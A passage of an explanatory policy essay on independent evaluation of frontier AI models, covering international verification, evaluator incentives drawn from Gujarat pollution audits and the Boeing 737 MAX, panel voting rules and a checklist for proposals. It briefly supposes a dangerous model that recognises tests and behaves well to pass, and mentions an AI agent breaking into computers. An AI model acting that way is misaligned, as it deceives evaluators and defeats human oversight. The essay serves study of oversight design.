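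By early December, the United States and China had agreed to talk and to warn each other but had not announced a common requirement for developers. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He argues that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

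Even the incident channel depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He expects one trigger for the channel to be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. The United States has no federal law that requires such reports, and California's law covers a loss of control only if someone is hurt. A domestic reporting mandate would also make the American side of the channel more useful.

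### Checking that a rival complies

Two governments that shared a safety requirement would need a way to verify compliance as well as a way to communicate. Each would want to know that the other's developers were not secretly training a model that had skipped the tests. Training and internal use are much harder to observe than a public release, and Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden models suggests that a long delay in detecting them could be enough to undo an agreement.

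Frontier training uses thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which helps inspectors. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched it. In principle, inspectors would not need to watch the run as it happened to confirm that the developer had followed a rule about training.

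In a 2025 review, Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent approaches. Some rely on security features built into the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Using several at once should help, because anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a secret project, the project would escape all three one time in eight. But Baker and colleagues cautioned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

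Verification also has to protect secrets, because a government will not let a rival's inspectors near its data centres if they might leave with the design of its best model. Better algorithms make verification harder, since a country that needs fewer chips for a dangerous model can hide them more easily. The open letter of September 2026 called for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which suggests that its signatories did not think the existing ones were good enough.

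A government can impose some requirements at home without waiting for these tools. A predictable review of a month or two before release would take away part of the United States' present lead over open-weight models, and a smaller part of its lead in hacking. Requiring approval before each large training run, or a demonstration that takes half a year, could eliminate the whole lead unless China did the same. For these stricter versions, verification matters as much as a proof of feasibility, because showing that a system can be both safe and competitive would not reassure a government that thought its rival was secretly building a faster one.

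## What makes an independent verdict credible

Bengio wants developers to satisfy "independent scientists", but the phrase doesn't specify who picks the scientists, who pays them, what they may see or what they may publish. A favourable verdict is informative only if the same scientists would have announced an unfavourable one if the evidence had supported it. The best evidence on how to achieve this comes from pollution audits in western India.

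### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring many of the more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The scheme's formal safeguards limited an audit firm to three consecutive years with the same factory and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors who filed false reports.

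*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and put them under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy, with the least accurate quarter of auditors getting about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

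Near the end of the experiment, the same technicians re-measured a sample of factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the technicians' readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

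Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut such reports by about 80%. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as non-compliant, a report of compliance was true about 66% of the time under the old rules and 92% of the time under the new ones.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was less likely to report compliance at a factory that had not hired it. The old system therefore failed mostly because of its incentives, and removing a few dishonest firms would not have fixed it.

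The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't establish which rule mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. Re-checks also strongly deter anyone who cheats often. If an auditor falsified ten readings, and each had a one in five chance of a re-check, there would be about an 89% chance that technicians re-measured at least one.

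A regulator could copy much of this for AI. It could assign evaluators at random from a licensed pool, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second team rerun a random fifth of their tests. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and far fewer organisations can test a frontier model properly. Gujarat's re-checks also worked because both teams could measure the same smoke. With AI, a second team can rerun a test of whether a model helps with a pathogen, but it has no instrument for measuring whether a safety case is convincing.

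Most AI evaluation still follows the old Gujarat pattern, in which the company chooses and pays its auditor. California's two auditor laws restrict conflicts of interest but don't change this arrangement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they must be cautious if they want companies to give them access again. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for a good rating. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a pooled fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. In September 2026 her organisation published a proposal for a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and assign them to audits neutrally.

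METR avoids part of the problem by relying on donations. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It also took no fee for its inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face. Donors have opinions too, and many who give to AI safety organisations already worry about AI, but a donor can't reward METR for approving a particular product the way a developer could.

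### What the evaluator can see

METR depended on OpenAI for access during the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI let METR's staff, and a Redwood Research employee working for them, spend six days in its offices, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. METR's report was unflattering, which is good evidence that METR was free to criticise. But METR could report only on what OpenAI had let it examine, and OpenAI could have refused to let it in.

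New York has the opposite arrangement. In 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched a state-run AI testing programme at Binghamton University, which Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes as the first in the country. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. AI companies can't choose these scientists, but the programme can study only what the companies disclose publicly. It won't be able to examine unreleased models, which Bengio fears most. The RAISE Act will require companies to disclose more from January, but not the models themselves.

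Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer without being its employees, could in principle combine independence with access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators such as METR would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises and assess how well its models do what people intend. Apollo Research's four-month assessment inside OpenAI is an early example. But the companies still decide which evaluators to let in, and they can end the arrangement unless a law requires it.

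More than 200 researchers and evaluators went further in a letter that month, asking companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as company safety staff. Having several groups would make it harder for a company to rely on one friendly evaluator, and each group could catch what another missed.

Long placements could also weaken an evaluator's judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment did become more truthful when their incentives changed, but they spent only about three days a year at each factory. An evaluator who spends four months among a company's staff may come to share their assumptions. A regulator could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators.

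Gottheimer's objection that outside testers lack security clearances, reported by MeriTalk, applies to some tests much more than others. An evaluator may need secret information to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon would work, but not to find out whether the model lies to its users. Governments already give security clearances to defence contractors, and they could do the same for evaluators or run the classified tests themselves. However, evaluators who learn classified facts may be unable to explain their verdicts in public.

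Researchers who test a system uninvited are a useful check on those the company selected. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wrote that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much safety research, so a researcher who exposed a flaw risked losing an account or being sued. They asked Congress to pass a law protecting good-faith testing. Such a law would place little burden on companies, but outsiders would still see only the released product.

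### Access without independence at Boeing

The people who checked Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had excellent access but very little independence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees judge on the agency's behalf whether a design meets FAA rules, and they remain on the manufacturer's payroll while they do so.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor. False readings triggered it on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

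The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) documents four instances in which Boeing employees who represented the FAA failed to represent its interests. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of the representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to avoid emphasising that MCAS was a new function, because Boeing feared that emphasising this would bring more scrutiny and more pilot training.

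In 2016 a representative asked colleagues whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly and what a faulty sensor would do. Both problems were central to the two crashes. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. In an internal survey that year, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

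Democratic staff wrote the House report, but Senate Commerce Committee staff under a Republican chairman also criticised Boeing's influence over its examiners. They found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions during recertification, after both crashes.

The MAX is a single case that investigators studied with hindsight, so it can't establish how often delegation fails. Manufacturers' employees also did delegated safety work during two decades in which flying became much safer. But the case is still a serious warning about letting AI developers certify themselves, because aviation had a long record of accidents to learn from and a regulator with experienced engineers, and AI has much less of either.

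### Fixing the standard before the test

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, replied that "it was compliant and not safe, and people died", as Good Morning America reported. Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety, so the software received less scrutiny than it needed. An AI developer has similar control over what evaluators examine if it decides which of its model's abilities count as dangerous.

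Even a law can set too narrow a standard. In 2021 New York City required audits of AI hiring tools, but the law's narrow scope seems to have kept it from changing employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote the report, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do only the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which is a good reason to make that minimum demanding.

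Someone other than the developer should set the pass mark before the results arrive. Suppose a dangerous model has only a 5% chance of passing any one version of a test. If its developer can run twenty versions and submit the best result, the model has a 64% chance of passing at least one without the developer falsifying anything, assuming the results are independent. To prevent this, the evaluator could record the tests, the number of attempts and the pass mark in advance, and publish every result.

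The evaluator also needs permission to report dangers that the standard does not mention. An evaluator who had noticed the sensor problem at Boeing would have been little help if the rules allowed reports only on checklist items.

### Who may publish the verdict

An opinion article in Financial Express accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of welcoming scrutiny as long as evaluators don't decide what the public learns. But it also reports that Amodei wants evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control by the companies, and that OpenAI has called for editorial independence. The evaluators' letter asks for full editorial control, and the companies' stated positions sound much closer to that than the accusation suggests.

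The harder question is who decides what evaluators must leave out. A company has a good reason to keep instructions for defeating its safeguards secret, but it can use the same reason to hide an embarrassing result. The article proposes letting the company correct errors and point out security risks, then having an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. The public would still see the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions, and a note of any serious disagreement. This arrangement is sensible if the company doesn't also choose the reviewer.

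An evaluator also needs the company's staff to speak freely, and a dispute at OpenAI has made that look riskier. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the case included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Wall Street Journal named the researchers as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all of whom had recently posted publicly about AI risk. Korbak had said he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face inquiry, but the Journal did not report that this work was connected to the dismissals.

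In an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the researchers urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. They warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking up. OpenAI replied on 9 October that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. OpenAI also said in the statement that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

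Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth, because OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers shared or with whom. Companies need to enforce confidentiality, even against people with good motives. But even if OpenAI was entirely right, an employee who gets an unexpected question from an evaluator now has a reason to wait for a lawyer's approval before answering. A legal requirement could make staff less afraid to answer by listing in advance what they may tell an evaluator and protecting them from dismissal when they keep to the list.

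### When the experts disagree

Evaluators with good access and no conflicts of interest may still disagree. In September Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, while Yann LeCun blames the year's incidents on engineering failures. If both sat on a panel, they might read the same safety case very differently.

In a simple example, nine scientists each accept a safe model 90% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the number of votes required for approval has a large effect on both kinds of error:

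| Votes needed to approve | Chance of refusing a safe model | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of approving a dangerous model if the tests might mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 61% | 1 in 2 million | 1.9% |
| Seven of nine | 5% | 1 in 3,200 | 4.8% |
| Five of nine | 0.1% | 2% | 6.9% |

The last column shows the results if there is a 5% chance that a dangerous model recognises the tests and behaves well, in which case each scientist is as likely to accept it as to accept a safe model. A panel that must be unanimous then approves a dangerous model about 1 time in 50 instead of 1 in 2 million. Adding votes does little to prevent a mistake that everyone shares, so the panel would gain more from members who rely on different kinds of evidence, such as records of internal use or a study of the model's inner workings.

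Requiring a unanimous vote would mostly lead to safe models being refused. It gives every member a veto, so a member who opposes all frontier AI could block every application, and a government that wanted a ban could get one by appointing that person. A simple majority is more likely to approve dangerous models. A model could pass despite serious objections from four of the nine members, and a government could change the outcome by replacing one scientist.

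Publishing dissents can bring a warning to people who can act on it, even though it does not change who wins the vote. The Boeing representative who asked about faulty sensors in 2016 might well have lost a vote among colleagues, but if the FAA had read those questions, it could have demanded a test. Publication can also let officials cite a lone dissenting scientist to justify approving a dangerous model or refusing a safe one. Dissenters may also keep quiet if they fear for their careers, as many of Boeing's representatives did.

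A reasonable compromise would be to require seven of nine votes for approval and publish every dissent. A dissenter who described a specific failure that nobody had tested for could also require one more test before the panel decided. This would limit the power of a member who rejects everything, because a general feeling of danger would not be enough to delay approval.

The panel could instead estimate the risk and leave the limit to ministers, much as the British committee's plan would. This separates disagreement about how likely a disaster is from disagreement about how much risk is acceptable, which a vote mixes together. But someone still has to decide how to combine the estimates. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, eight scientists put the risk at 1 in 100,000, and the ninth puts it at 1 in 100. The model passes easily if the panel uses the median estimate, 1 in 100,000, but fails if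 it uses the average, which is about 1 in 890, or eleven times the limit.

If each scientist is equally likely to be right, the average is the correct figure. The median protects better against a member who exaggerates, but it also gives almost no weight to a lone expert who has noticed something real. The panel should first find out why the ninth scientist's estimate is a thousand times higher than the others', since a new test may resolve the disagreement. If a large gap remains, a cautious regulator should use the average for irreversible harms. The law needs to name the method in advance, or whoever dislikes the result will argue for a different one.

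### What happens after a bad verdict

The new audit rules in Gujarat also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than factories under the old rules. A few very dirty factories under the old rules enlarge this difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for plants far above the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on getting below it. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report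 could lead to a severe penalty.

An AI company that can release its model whatever the evaluators find similarly has little reason to fix the problems they report. Nearly 30 countries have backed the joint statement calling for independent evaluations, but it can't keep a model off the market. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, thinks mid-sized countries could pool their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest companies to follow the statement's guidelines. That would give it some force, since few companies would want to lose so many customers. O'Shaughnessy doubts that an international framework can get far before the United States has a domestic one.

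Officials can also overrule an unfavorable verdict. The House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including over lightning protection on the 787 airliner. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents did not believe that the agency would address safety concerns. An elected government may have good reasons to accept a risk that scientists would refuse, but it should have to publish them under a named official's signature.

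Stronger consequences also give a company more reason to influence its evaluator. In the earlier example, a 30-day delay cost a developer about $1 billion, probably far more than an evaluator earns in fees. If a legislature gives evaluators the power to stop a release but lets developers choose and pay them, it will increase the pressure on evaluators without protecting them from it.

### A test for any proposed requirement

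To judge a proposal, a reader can imagine that an evaluator has found a model too dangerous to release and the company disagrees. Six questions then matter:

1. Could the company have chosen a more lenient evaluator, or can it drop this one next time?
2. Could the evaluator examine unreleased models, training records and staff accounts, or only what the company chose to show?
3. Did someone other than the company set the pass mark before the results arrived?
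4. Will the public learn the conclusion even if the company objects?
5. If the experts are split, does the rule say who prevails, and will the losing side's reasons appear in public?
6. Does the model stay off the market while the dispute continues?

The White House Accord does badly on this test because each company hires its own auditor, sets its own standard, and can release the model while the dispute continues.

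The American AI Security Act does better, mainly because a company could not replace the National Security Agency with a friendlier reviewer or ignore its recommendations. But an intelligence agency is unlikely to publish much of what it finds, and the company could release the model if the agency missed its deadline.
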